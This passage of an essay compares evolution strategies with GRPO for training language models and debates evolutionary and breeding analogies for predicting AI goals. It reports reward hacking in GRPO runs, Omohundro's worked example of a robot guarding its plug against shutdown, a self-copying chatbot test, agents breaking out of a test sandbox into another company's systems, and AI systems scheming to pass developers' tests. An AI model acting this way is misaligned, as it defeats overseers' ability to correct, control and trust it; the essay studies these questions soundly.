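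In most of the other comparisons, the two methods are close. Abdi and colleagues usually found GRPO ahead by a few points, but the gap was much larger for a small Llama model on Countdown, which reached 37.6 per cent with GRPO and 15.2 per cent with ES. Hoy and colleagues tested a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 100 rounds, ES was well behind on chemistry and slightly ahead on the other three. After 300 rounds, it was ahead on all four by between 1.5 and about 5 points.

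Because the models score about equally well on the task, researchers can look for other differences between them.

### Rewarding only brevity

Qiu and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to the question of goals. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions and rewarded it only for brief answers, whether or not they were right.

Some GRPO runs ended in reward hacking, where the model produced short strings of meaningless symbols instead of words. This happened when the penalty for moving away from the base model (the model before this training) was absent or very weak, and a stronger penalty prevented it. ES had no such penalty, but none of its runs produced nonsense.

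The table gives averages and standard deviations over four independent runs per setting. β is the strength of the penalty and σ is the size of the noise. The last column uses KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's.

| Training | Nonsense in some runs | Brevity reward | Change from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | Yes | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
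| GRPO, β = 0.01 | Yes | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | No | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | No | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | No | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | No | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

The averages leave out the runs that hacked the reward, so the top two rows understate how much GRPO's results varied. Qiu and colleagues put GRPO's standard deviation at 15.5 times that of ES, which matches GRPO's widest spread divided by ES's narrowest (0.062 and 0.004). Dividing GRPO's narrowest spread by the wider of the two for ES gives a ratio of about 5, which is still a large difference.

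The absence of hacking is weaker evidence than the small spread. The table covers eight ES runs, and if ES hacked this reward in one run out of four, all eight would still be free of hacking about 10 per cent of the time.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. GRPO explores by choosing each word partly at random, so a long series of choices gives it many chances to find one symbol that scores well. ES rewards a setting of the parameters only if nearby settings, produced by adding noise, also score well, and they expect that the settings near a hacked solution usually score poorly. They say that direct evidence for this explanation is still missing.

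Experiments on much smaller networks give some support to the part about neighbours. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, trained networks of between a few hundred and about a million parameters to balance poles, cross rooms and control simulated robots. They then added increasing noise to each trained network until half of the noisy versions failed. Networks trained with ES tolerated the most noise. Those trained with PPO, a gradient-based method, tolerated less in every setting where the researchers compared them.

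So ES does seem to select for solutions that still work after small changes to their parameters. This would protect against a hack only if small changes broke the hack. A string of odd symbols may well depend on precise parameter values, but flattery is more likely to be a broad habit that a little noise wouldn't remove, in which case ES wouldn't select against it. Qiu and colleagues call ES inherently less prone to reward hacking and less likely to erase a model's ethical guardrails, but their evidence doesn't support such broad claims. They tested one model on one reward and didn't measure guardrails.

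Training runs with similar scores can still differ in their goals. Hoy and colleagues trained their Qwen model on four tasks in sequence, using three random seeds. Right after training on a task, accuracy varied by about a point or less between ES runs and by 1 to 7 points between GRPO runs. (Some of that variation was there before training, since the untrained model's maths score already varied by 4 points between the GRPO runs.) But ES was less consistent in how much it changed the model's outputs on the other tasks relative to the trained one. This ratio averaged 0.53 for ES, with a standard deviation of 0.41, and 0.23 for GRPO, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Lenski's bacteria similarly varied more on other foods than on glucose.

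### Predicting the distance without knowing the task

Hoy and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the parameters, taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes. After training on Countdown, the distance was 87.28 for ES and 1.00 for GRPO. Over the whole sequence of tasks, ES moved the model between 87 and 107 times as far as GRPO did.

They explain this with a random walk. Suppose a parameter has no effect on the reward. Its noise is then unrelated to the rescaled rewards, so each round changes it by a random amount with a variance of α²/*N*. Variances of independent steps add up, which gives α²*T*/*N* after *T* rounds. If almost all of the *d* parameters behave like this, the squared distance is

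$$\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, d\, T}{N}$$

For the Countdown stage, α was 0.00075, *d* about 4 billion, *T* 100 and *N* 30, so

$$\sqrt{\frac{(0.00075)^2 \times 4{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 100}{30}} = \sqrt{7{,}500} \approx 86.6$$

The prediction is within one per cent of the measured distance. It also holds for the later tasks, each of which added another 100 rounds:

| Last task trained | Predicted distance, ES | Measured distance, ES | Measured distance, GRPO |
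|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| Reading comprehension | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula includes nothing about the tasks, so anyone could have predicted the distance almost exactly without knowing whether the model was learning chemistry or arithmetic. That prediction would not have helped them work out what the model would do afterwards.

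The distance is less alarming than it sounds because it is spread over 4 billion parameters. A single noisy copy in the first round is about 95 away from the base model, since the distance is σ√*d*, where σ was 0.0015 and *d* is the number of parameters. After 100 rounds of training on Countdown, the model was closer to the base model than that noisy copy was.

The random walk resembles genetic drift, and a larger population weakens both. Using 120 copies instead of 30 would halve the distance. This helps explain why teams report such different ratios between the distances ES and GRPO move a model. Abdi and colleagues found a roughly thousandfold difference after 500 rounds. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that ES moved four models between 41 and 44 times as far as GRPO did.

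Ba and colleagues tested whether the small changes matter by undoing them. They reset every parameter that had changed by less than 0.0015, which is about the size of the change a single round can produce. This removed between 78 and 93 per cent of the changes, depending on the model, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable. They also examined the largest changes in two of the models and found most of them in the normalization layers, a small part of the network that rescales the signals passing through it. Hoy and colleagues used a different method and found that the parameters in those layers depart most from the random walk, so both results suggest that ES does not change these layers purely at random.

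Although the two trained models were far apart, Hoy and colleagues found no barrier between them. They mixed the parameters of the ES model and the GRPO model in ratios of 1:3, 1:1 and 3:1. The mixtures did about as well as the original models, and sometimes better. They would probably have done badly if the two models solved the tasks in incompatible ways.

This is consistent with the random walk, because most of the difference between the models lies in directions that don't affect these tasks. It also suggests that ES and GRPO didn't reach radically different solutions, though it doesn't prove the solutions were the same. The researchers measured the mixtures' accuracy on the trained tasks, which, like the ordinary CoinRun levels, can't distinguish between goals that earn the same reward.

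### Forgetting

A parameter with no effect on the training reward may still affect something else. If so, an ES-trained model should slowly lose abilities that don't affect the reward, and Abdi and colleagues report this. They trained a Qwen model on Countdown and regularly tested it on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. Under ES, the Countdown score had nearly stopped rising after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended roughly 10 per cent below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed level under GRPO.

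The decline may have continued because ES rescales the rewards in every round. This turns even tiny, accidental differences between the copies' rewards into steps of the usual size, so the random walk doesn't slow down when learning does. By contrast, under GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, a problem that the model always solves produces no update.

Hoy and colleagues found a more mixed pattern. Over their four tasks, the ES-trained model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while the GRPO-trained model's rose to 78.3. On a test of following instructions, the ES-trained model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO-trained model lost 1.3. ES badly damaged what the model had learned from earlier tasks when it ran for 300 rounds per task, but did much less harm at 100 rounds.

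Ba and colleagues dispute that ES causes forgetting in general. They point out that Abdi and colleagues used only one model, one training task and one test of old abilities, and they suspect that the model overfitted to its small training set of 200 examples. Ba and colleagues trained three models on school-level maths problems and tested them on five other kinds of task. With 32 attempts per question, all three models became more likely on average to find a right answer after ES, and less likely after GRPO. Overfitting may partly explain the forgetting, but Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task, so the studies don't separate the effects of a small training set from those of too many rounds.

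In the smaller networks of Nisioti and colleagues, ES usually retained old skills well. Each network faced a series of twenty tasks, with no signal when the task changed. The researchers scored each method by how well it learned new tasks minus how much it forgot. ES was significantly better than every gradient-based method in eight of the eighteen settings, and no gradient-based method was significantly better than the evolutionary ones in any. A robot-running task was an exception, because the gradient-based methods learned it better even when it never changed.

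The experiments also included a genetic algorithm, which resembles natural selection more closely than ES does. It keeps an archive of the best networks and makes mutated copies of them, instead of averaging all the networks into one. The genetic algorithm forgot more than ES in every setting but was often better at learning something new.

In two of the games, the researchers repeatedly reversed the effect of the actions, so that left became right. ES learned only one of the two arrangements. At each switch its noisy copies all scored almost the same, which removed the differences in fitness that Lewontin's second condition requires. The genetic algorithm, which keeps a more varied population, fully learned both. So even the two evolutionary methods produced networks with different skills, although the tasks and rewards were identical.

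Nisioti and colleagues call the evidence from language models inconclusive, which seems fair. The tests so far cover knowledge, reasoning and obedience to simple instructions, so they do not show whether ES would preserve a model's honesty or its refusal to do harm. A developer would most want to know this before using ES on a model that has already had safety training.

### The range of answers

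Ba and colleagues found another difference that an ordinary accuracy score misses. They measured how often a model answers correctly on the first attempt and how often at least one of 32 attempts is correct. The second measure shows whether the model can still reach a correct answer that it rarely gives.

They also split the training between the two methods, in both orders, without increasing the total number of updates. The table shows their results, averaged over six tests, for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on the school-level maths problems.

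| Training | Right at the first attempt (%) | Right at least once in 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 78.6 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 77.0 |
| ES | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| ES, then GRPO | 46.7 | 76.5 |
| GRPO, then ES | 46.6 | 78.5 |

GRPO improved the model's first-attempt accuracy but narrowed its range of answers. It tends to make common, successful answers even more common, until the rarer ones almost disappear. ES improved first-attempt accuracy less but widened the range. On the largest of the three models tested, ES lowered first-attempt accuracy from 60.1 to 59.6 per cent.

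The last two rows are the most relevant to forecasting. The two orders of training gave nearly the same accuracy at the first attempt, but differed by 2 points over 32 attempts. On a set of difficult science questions, the difference was nearly 14 points, with 79.3 per cent when GRPO came last and 92.9 per cent when ES did. Someone who knew the starting model, the reward and the mixture of methods would still have needed to know the order to predict these results.

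A model that concentrates on a few kinds of answer may be easier to predict in familiar situations, because it behaves much the same way each time. One that keeps a wider range may also keep more of the base model's unwanted behaviour. These are guesses about the models' goals, based on data about their answers. None of these teams ran a test like moving the coin, which shows whether a model learned the intended goal or another that led to the same behaviour in training.

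### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines the insides of networks that produce the same image. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its shade, so running it on every point draws the whole image. Plotting the activity of any single unit inside the network in the same way shows what that unit contributes.

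Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and the site bred mutated versions of the networks that drew them. Nobody had set out to produce the final images, which included a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same images, and the resulting images were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

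The two networks were very different inside. In the evolved skull network, the units formed recognizable parts of the picture, and changing one parameter could open the mouth or make an eye wink while the rest still looked like a skull. In the gradient-trained copy, many units held odd patches with no obvious connection to a face, and changing a parameter tended to distort the image in several places at once. Kumar and colleagues call this disorderly arrangement a fractured entangled representation. Their ideal, which the evolved networks approach, is a unified factored representation, in which the network stores each regularity once and can vary it separately from the others.

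The evolved networks were the tidy ones, which is the opposite of what one might expect from descriptions of evolution as an arbitrary process. If something similar were true of goals, two systems could behave identically in training even though one had a single, coherent aim and the other had a patchwork of aims that stopped working together in new situations.

But the comparison changed much more than the search method. The Picbreeder networks started small and grew over many generations, human visitors chose which ones survived, and there was no target image. Gradient descent was used to reproduce a finished picture in one go. The tidiness may come from the lack of a fixed target, or from people's preference for images that vary in interesting ways, rather than from mutation. ES training of a language model has none of these features. It starts with a network that gradient descent has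 already organized and optimizes it for a fixed reward.

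## Who sets the criterion: breeding, domestication and planned drives

Visitors to Picbreeder chose which networks had descendants, though they never changed a network's parameters directly. Nobody makes that choice in natural selection. Some researchers think this difference matters more than the search method, because a process that people control need not produce the drives that evolution gave animals.

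### The case for planned drives

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that the intelligence of AI systems can serve whatever goals people set. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built survival and reproduction into the nervous system as instincts. They reason that AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

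They also point to animals in which intelligence and dominance do not go together. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. Males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Humans may associate intelligence with dominance because cleverness helped our ancestors win status.

This is a good reason not to expect intelligence alone to produce a desire for power. The further inference, that AI will have "whatever goals we set", is weaker. A survival drive may have other sources, and developers set the reward rather than the goal itself. Langosco and colleagues rewarded their agents for reaching a coin, but the agents learned to run to the right.

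### Survival as a means to other goals

Omohundro (2007) described one such source in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracted this. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being turned off would stop it from playing, which is a very bad outcome by its own values, so it will try to prevent that. It will also try to get more computing power and energy, because they help with chess and almost any other goal. Philosophers call this argument instrumental convergence.

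For example, suppose the robot values only winning games, and would win 10,000 more if it kept running, but there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it tonight. It can cut that chance to 10 per cent by guarding the plug, which takes up time in which it would have won 100 games. It can expect 5,000 wins if it does nothing, and 0.9 × 9,900 = 8,910 if it guards the plug. It would therefore prefer to guard the plug even if it had no fear of death, and the same calculation would apply if it valued paperclips instead of wins.

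If the argument is right, a forecaster who doesn't know a capable system's goal can still predict that the system will resist being switched off. The prediction is coarse, like predicting that squirrels will have some way of surviving the winter.

Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, replies that the argument assumes AI systems have the kind of goals animals have. He points out that no chess program resists a reboot when it is about to deliver checkmate. Its goal covers one game, or even one move. He thinks developers should give AI systems such goals, which apply only while the system is running and always give way to new instructions. They might also add a clause that sets the reward to zero if the system ever resists shutdown.

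A robot whose only goal is to play well while it is on loses nothing when its owner unplugs it, so it gains nothing by guarding the plug. But such a goal has to be worded carefully. A robot that valued the percentage of its finished games that it won would benefit from being unplugged whenever it was losing, because the unfinished game wouldn't count. Omohundro also thinks the wording matters, because a robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins can raise the count without playing chess.

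But Boudry's remedy is meant to change a system's goals, and developers can only write it into the reward. The clause about resisting shutdown would change a network's parameters only if the network tried to resist during training and the scoring program detected it. Even then, the network might learn only to avoid resisting where the program could detect it. Boudry and Omohundro disagree about what follows from a given type of goal, and neither offers a way to predict which type training will produce.

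The evidence from existing systems is hard to interpret. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, 2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. In the test behind one of his examples, a chatbot was told to pursue its goal at all costs and was given explicit directions for how it might copy itself to another server. Such a test provides little evidence about whether the chatbot has a survival instinct, but it comes close to Omohundro's premise, because a single goal pursued at all costs is about as far from a bounded goal as possible.

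Boudry says in *What Does AI Want?* that language models want nothing beyond what their makers programmed into them and would sit idle forever if nobody asked them anything. This describes a chatbot better than it describes an agent that works through a long task alone. Once someone starts it, the agent has at least a temporary goal that an interruption would frustrate.

### Competition among AI systems

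Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems are subject to natural selection because they meet Lewontin's conditions for it. AI agents vary in their goals and abilities. New agents resemble old ones because developers copy, adapt or imitate what already works. Even a model trained from scratch inherits something if the company reuses the design and the data. Some agents also spread more than others because customers prefer them.

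In Hendrycks's example of which agents would spread, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second group of agents has more options, so it will generally outperform the first, and companies that insist on the stricter rule will lose business. He expects the most successful agents to be selfish, by which he means that they behave in ways that spread their own information at others' expense. They needn't intend this, just as a lion that kills another male's cubs doesn't intend to spread its genes.

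He presents this as a forecast that doesn't depend on how future systems work, and compares it to predicting eclipses before people understood gravity. But the forecast does depend on what happens to agents that get caught. Suppose that breaking rules raises an agent's earnings by 10 per cent and that companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings. If nobody catches the rule-breakers, they take over the market, as any type with a steady advantage does under the replicator equation. If companies catch and withdraw one in five of them each round, the rule-breakers' relative fitness is 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and they die out. Any catch rate above one in eleven is enough to make them die out.

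### Selection with someone in charge

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but regard them as a bare minimum. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places evolving populations along several dimensions, so that some are textbook cases of natural selection and others are marginal. Computer viruses, for example, are marginal because they spread at different rates but mostly don't mutate. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also marginal on most of the dimensions they discuss.

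| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Often engineers who expect a change to help |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a redesign from scratch |
| Inheritance | From a few parents in the previous generation | Ideas also pass between rival companies |
| What decides which variants spread | The environment, with no chooser | Developers, customers and regulators |

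Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. They argue that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition to establish that natural selection applies to AI, then switches to a narrower one when he concludes that AI systems will be selfish. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that this difference doesn't affect the definition, but say it is decisive for which traits one should predict.

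Dogs are the main example. Dog evolution meets Lewontin's conditions as well as wolf evolution does, and it has been ruthlessly competitive. But people usually kill a dog that attacks a human, or at least stop it from breeding, so the competition has favoured meekness and obedience.

In biology, the usual mark of domestication is human control of reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are fully domesticated by the same standard, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release.

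Domestication has limits even after thousands of years. In a plain-language summary of his work with Friederich, Boudry notes that dogs still bite and resist going to the vet, and that cattle and pigs still fight for their lives. Breeders had to start with animals that already had a strong drive to survive. AI developers have the advantage of not starting with such animals, but most language models first learn from text written by people, who do want to survive.

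Hendrycks could answer that no single breeder is in charge of AI. Companies compete, and the market may reward traits that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made air travel safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash, and regulators and courts punish them. They make a similar argument about nuclear power.

But everyone notices a plane crash and agrees that it is a failure. Customers also select AI systems, but they select for what they can see and enjoy. A customer may never notice that a system has flattered them, or may notice and like it. Boudry himself lists obsequiousness among the traits that people have selected for in ChatGPT. Hendrycks says that a product can spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful.

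### Domesticated but dangerous

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that selects AI systems for how well they kill has domesticated them in this sense, because it chooses which ones to copy. Breeders have also produced dogs for fighting, such as the American Bully XL, and these sometimes attack their owners.

A domesticated system can also do harm that nobody selected it for. A commenter on Boudry's essay raised the attack of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The research organisation METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI fully controlled which models it trained and released, but it didn't want this attack. The attack isn't a case of Darwinian selfishness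 either, because the agents' apparent aim had more to do with the test than with survival or dominance.

Domestication is hardest when a system understands how people are selecting it. If it already has aims its developers would object to, it may behave well to avoid being changed or discarded. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a system would undermine its own domestication. But they say this objection is close to circular, because a system would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, and Hendrycks was supposed to explain where those motives come from.

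This is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it doesn't help much with predicting goals. Almost any long-term aim could motivate scheming, so the hidden aim need not be selfish. A system could have picked up such an aim as an accidental proxy, with no history of competition. Boudry and Friederich leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper, so they don't address this possibility.

They add that a Darwinian version of the story would need many generations of systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever selecting effectively against the trend. They know of no compelling reason to expect that. One possible reason is that the developers' own tests might do the selecting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate systems have an unwanted aim and a test catches 90 of them, leaving ten among 910. Another test of the same quality would leave about one of those ten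 if they had passed by luck, but all ten if they had passed by recognising the test. When developers base the next generation on the survivors, any unwanted aims it inherits will come from systems that are good at passing tests.

How often this happens is an open question, and developers can respond by changing their tests or looking inside the network. But it shows that developers select on what they can detect, which may differ from what they care about. The same is true of the rule-breaking agents in the earlier example. Catching one in eleven was enough to hold them back, but an agent that broke rules only where nobody could catch it would keep the full advantage of breaking them.

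### Going feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, that of AI systems going feral. A domesticated animal goes feral when it escapes and starts choosing its own mates. An AI system would go feral if it began copying itself without supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied and competed for computing power and money, no one would be choosing which ones survived, and they expect natural selection to favour systems that resisted being switched off.

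The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think this danger is closer than Boudry does. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people impose the criterion and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. One scenario can turn into the other. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports their warning that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI systems will select for traits that help the systems escape. The general reason, as Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), is that the copies best at evading destruction go on to multiply.

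Boudry wrote to the journal PNAS that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close this situation is. They answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that where the possible damage is serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone precautions. Neither side has a measurement that would settle how close the situation is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

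The general behavior of feral AI systems would be easier to forecast than that of domesticated ones. Boudry expects any feral system that survives millions of rounds of selection to behave like a hardy weed, because survival would be the only criterion. A domesticated system's general behavior would depend on what the people in charge decided to select for. Boudry also thinks it would be very hard to predict which kinds of feral AI would cause trouble.

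### Breeders, engineers and nature

The LessWrong essay that likens training to breeding takes dogs as an encouraging example. It argues that the wrong test for AI is evolution's failure to make humans care about reproducing, which the use of contraception shows. Breeders selected dogs for behaving well around people, not for reproductive success in general. Compared with wolves, dogs have lower resting levels of stress hormone and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds that often attack people unprompted were deliberately bred to be aggressive.

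AI developers have more control than dog breeders. They choose the texts and tasks that a system learns from, they can reward any behaviour they like, and they needn't wait for a useful mutation. The essay also suggests that gradient training can give a network concepts that breeders could never put into a genome, though this is a separate question from who chooses the criterion.

Even so, the writer doubts that a superintelligent dog would be safe. It might remake the world for the benefit of dogs and replace people with better owners. Dogs evolved in homes where humans controlled the food and the doors, so their evolution never tested what a dog would do with that control.

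In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers with natural selection rather than with engineers who design a machine from first principles. They say developers change a system by trial and error until it has structures that produce the behaviour they want, and that the developers don't know what those structures are. Evolution produced the squirrel's urge to bury nuts in the same way.

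Boudry accepts much of this description. When Müller and colleagues objected that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward traits, he answered that this was true of all breeding until recently. For thousands of years people bred dogs without knowing anything about genes. The disagreement is partly about which of two features to compare:

| Process | Does anyone choose the criterion? | Does anyone understand how the result works inside? |
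|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | No | No |
| Traditional breeding | Yes | Hardly |
| Training a large network | Yes | Only in part |
| Designing an aircraft | Yes | Largely |

Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the last column, but their comparison leaves out the column before it. Unlike natural selection, a breeder can notice a bad trait and stop breeding from the animals that have it. How much this helps depends on whether the trait shows up in time.

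Breeding experiments have sometimes made crops poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene, and this happened often with potatoes. Boudry and Friederich use this example to show that breeders can choose without understanding the mechanism. That seems right, but the example also shows that choosing may guarantee little about the result, since the breeders had complete control over which potatoes they planted and still got a poison that none of them had selected for.

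### The farm foxes

In Siberia in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms, choosing the parents of each generation by how they reacted to people. His colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the work after his death and described the method in 1999. An experimenter offered a young fox food by hand while trying to stroke it, and scored its response. Usually no more than one male in 20 and one female in five went on to breed. The experimenters kept the foxes in cages and limited their contact with people, so that training would not explain any change.

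In the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a new top class for foxes that were eager for human contact, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the young foxes were in this class, by the twentieth 35 per cent, and by 1999 between 70 and 80 per cent. The team also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile.

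This result strongly supports Zador and LeCun's view. People chose a disposition, selected for it without knowing which genes were involved, and got it within a human lifetime. The two lines went in opposite directions because the breeders wanted them to, which also counts against any strong reading of the claim that developers are in the position of natural selection.

But the tame foxes also changed in ways nobody had selected for. Some had white patches, curled tails or floppy ears, and Trut reported changes in their skulls and breeding seasons. Dogs, pigs and cattle have many of the same traits. Belyaev had expected something like this, because he thought genes for tameness act through hormones that also affect how the body develops. On his account, the traits are by-products in Tooby and Cosmides's sense. Someone might have predicted them from knowing other domestic animals, but not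 from the scoring sheet for tameness.

In 2020 Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues disputed where the traits had come from. They traced the foxes' ancestors to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the nineteenth century. Old photographs and records showed that tame foxes and foxes with white spots lived there long before Belyaev's experiment, so its founding foxes may already have carried the traits. Trut and others rejected this interpretation.

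Trut's own figures from 1999 partly support both sides. A white star on the forehead appeared in about 124 of every 1,000 tame foxes and 7 of every 1,000 farm foxes not selected for tameness. For curled tails, the rates were 94 and 8 per 1,000. Floppy ears, probably the best-known trait, were almost equally common in the two groups, at 2.3 and 1.7 per 1,000. All three traits occurred without selection for tameness, as Lord and colleagues would expect, but white stars and curled tails became much more common with it. Tameness and white stars could share a cause, or the increase could be genetic drift, if a few of the foxes that happened to be tame also happened to carry the gene for a star.

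The answer affects what a second breeder should expect. If selecting for tameness produces white stars, it should do so in foxes from anywhere. If the stars came from the Canadian founders, a breeder who starts with other foxes may never see one, and predicting them requires examining the founders. In both cases, the breeder can't predict the stars from the criterion alone.

Belyaev chose a criterion and bred foxes that met it, but biologists still disagree about whether he predicted what else those foxes would be like. Similarly, developers who choose a good reward have not thereby predicted what else their system will be like. The white stars on the foxes' coats are harmless and easy to see, but an unplanned goal in an AI system might be harmful and hard to detect.

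## What is being shaped: a genome or a network that already has concepts

Belyaev chose foxes by how they behaved, but their cubs inherited only genes. Each cub had to grow its own brain and learn about people for itself. Gradient training directly changes the network that produces the behaviour. If this difference matters, training may be better compared to what happens during one animal's life than to the evolution of a species over many generations.

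### Two levels

Natural selection changes how common different genomes are. A genome guides the growth of a brain, including its reward circuits and learning rules. The reward circuits make some experiences pleasant and others painful, and the learning rules determine how experience changes the connections between neurons. What an animal comes to care about depends on these inherited circuits and rules and on what happens to it.

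The kibbutz children had apparently inherited a rule that reduces sexual interest in people they grew up with, but no genome could contain a list of those people. To predict whom a particular adult would avoid as a sexual partner, you would need to know both the rule and who else had been in the nursery.

The human genome has about three billion letters, too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections individually. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe evolution's effect on learning as optimizing a network's initial condition, the state from which it starts to learn. They contrast this with genetic algorithms, which mutate a network's weights directly. The evolution strategies experiments on language models also changed weights directly, so by this distinction they imitated evolution's random variation but had no equivalent of a genome.

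The two levels may overlap. Hamidi and Deacon review theories in which something like natural selection also happens inside a brain. In one of them, patterns of neural activity spread to neighbouring groups of neurons according to how well they solve a problem. Hamidi and Deacon admit that these mechanisms are hypothetical.

People who compare training with evolution match up the parts differently from people who compare it with learning:

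| In biology | If training is like evolution | If training is like learning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training algorithm | The developers |
| The genome | The network's parameters | The training code, including the reward |
| Learning within a lifetime | Whatever the finished model learns in use | Training |

The squirrel's compulsive hoarding is evidence about what a trained network will pursue if training is like evolution, but if training is like learning, the more useful question is how a child who enjoys playing with a dog grows up fond of dogs.

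### Pope's case for human learning

Quintin Pope, who writes about AI on the Alignment Forum, argues that human evolution provides very little usable evidence about the goals of AI systems and that human learning provides much more.

One of his reasons is that evolution can influence thinking only indirectly, through genes that build a learner, whereas gradient descent, like learning, changes the system that does the thinking. Another is that a genome has few parameters compared with a brain or a modern neural network, and experience with neural networks suggests that the number of parameters strongly affects how a system learns.

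Learning also gets far more feedback than natural selection. Pope assumes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In the same time, selection makes one slight change to the balance of genes in the population.

Finally, there is more evidence about human learning than about human evolution. Billions of people have formed values, with somewhat different reward circuits and in different surroundings, and researchers can observe them and run experiments. The human species evolved once, under conditions that nobody knows in much detail. In thinking about how goals form, Pope at first gave human learning about 60 per cent of the weight and evolution about 4 per cent. He later said he had shifted a lot of weight towards results from machine learning itself.

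He also claims, more precisely, that once we know a person's reward circuits, learning process and environment, the history of how evolution produced them gives us no further information about that person's values.

This changes what we can infer from the human taste for sweets. Pope argues that each person learns from the beginning, so an ancestral human and a modern one are two separate training runs, not one system that trained in one environment and then moved to another, as writers often assume. A modern child who loves ice cream has learned normally from rewards she really received, but those rewards have become a poor guide to fitness. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was right and the agents learned the wrong goal from it.

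Pope finds the evidence from people fairly encouraging. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that giving this person much more power would change that. He doesn't claim that people pursue reward itself. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed a family member.

His argument about the mechanism is convincing, but the evidence for it is limited. Human reward circuits are all variations on one design, so even billions of people provide little information about what a very different reward would produce. No one has been raised with, for example, a reward circuit that gives pleasure only when software passes its tests.

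The argument about feedback also depends on the stage of training. When a language model learns to predict text, every word provides a correction. In reinforcement learning, it may write a long answer and receive a single number, so several goals are much more likely to fit the same feedback. This feedback is still far more informative than that of natural selection, such as how many grandchildren an organism has.

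### The programmer in evolution's place

Steven Byrnes makes a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's). His example is a program that learns to play Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code for training and running the program, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions correspond to the trained player. Evolution has no part in the example because engineers wrote the code.

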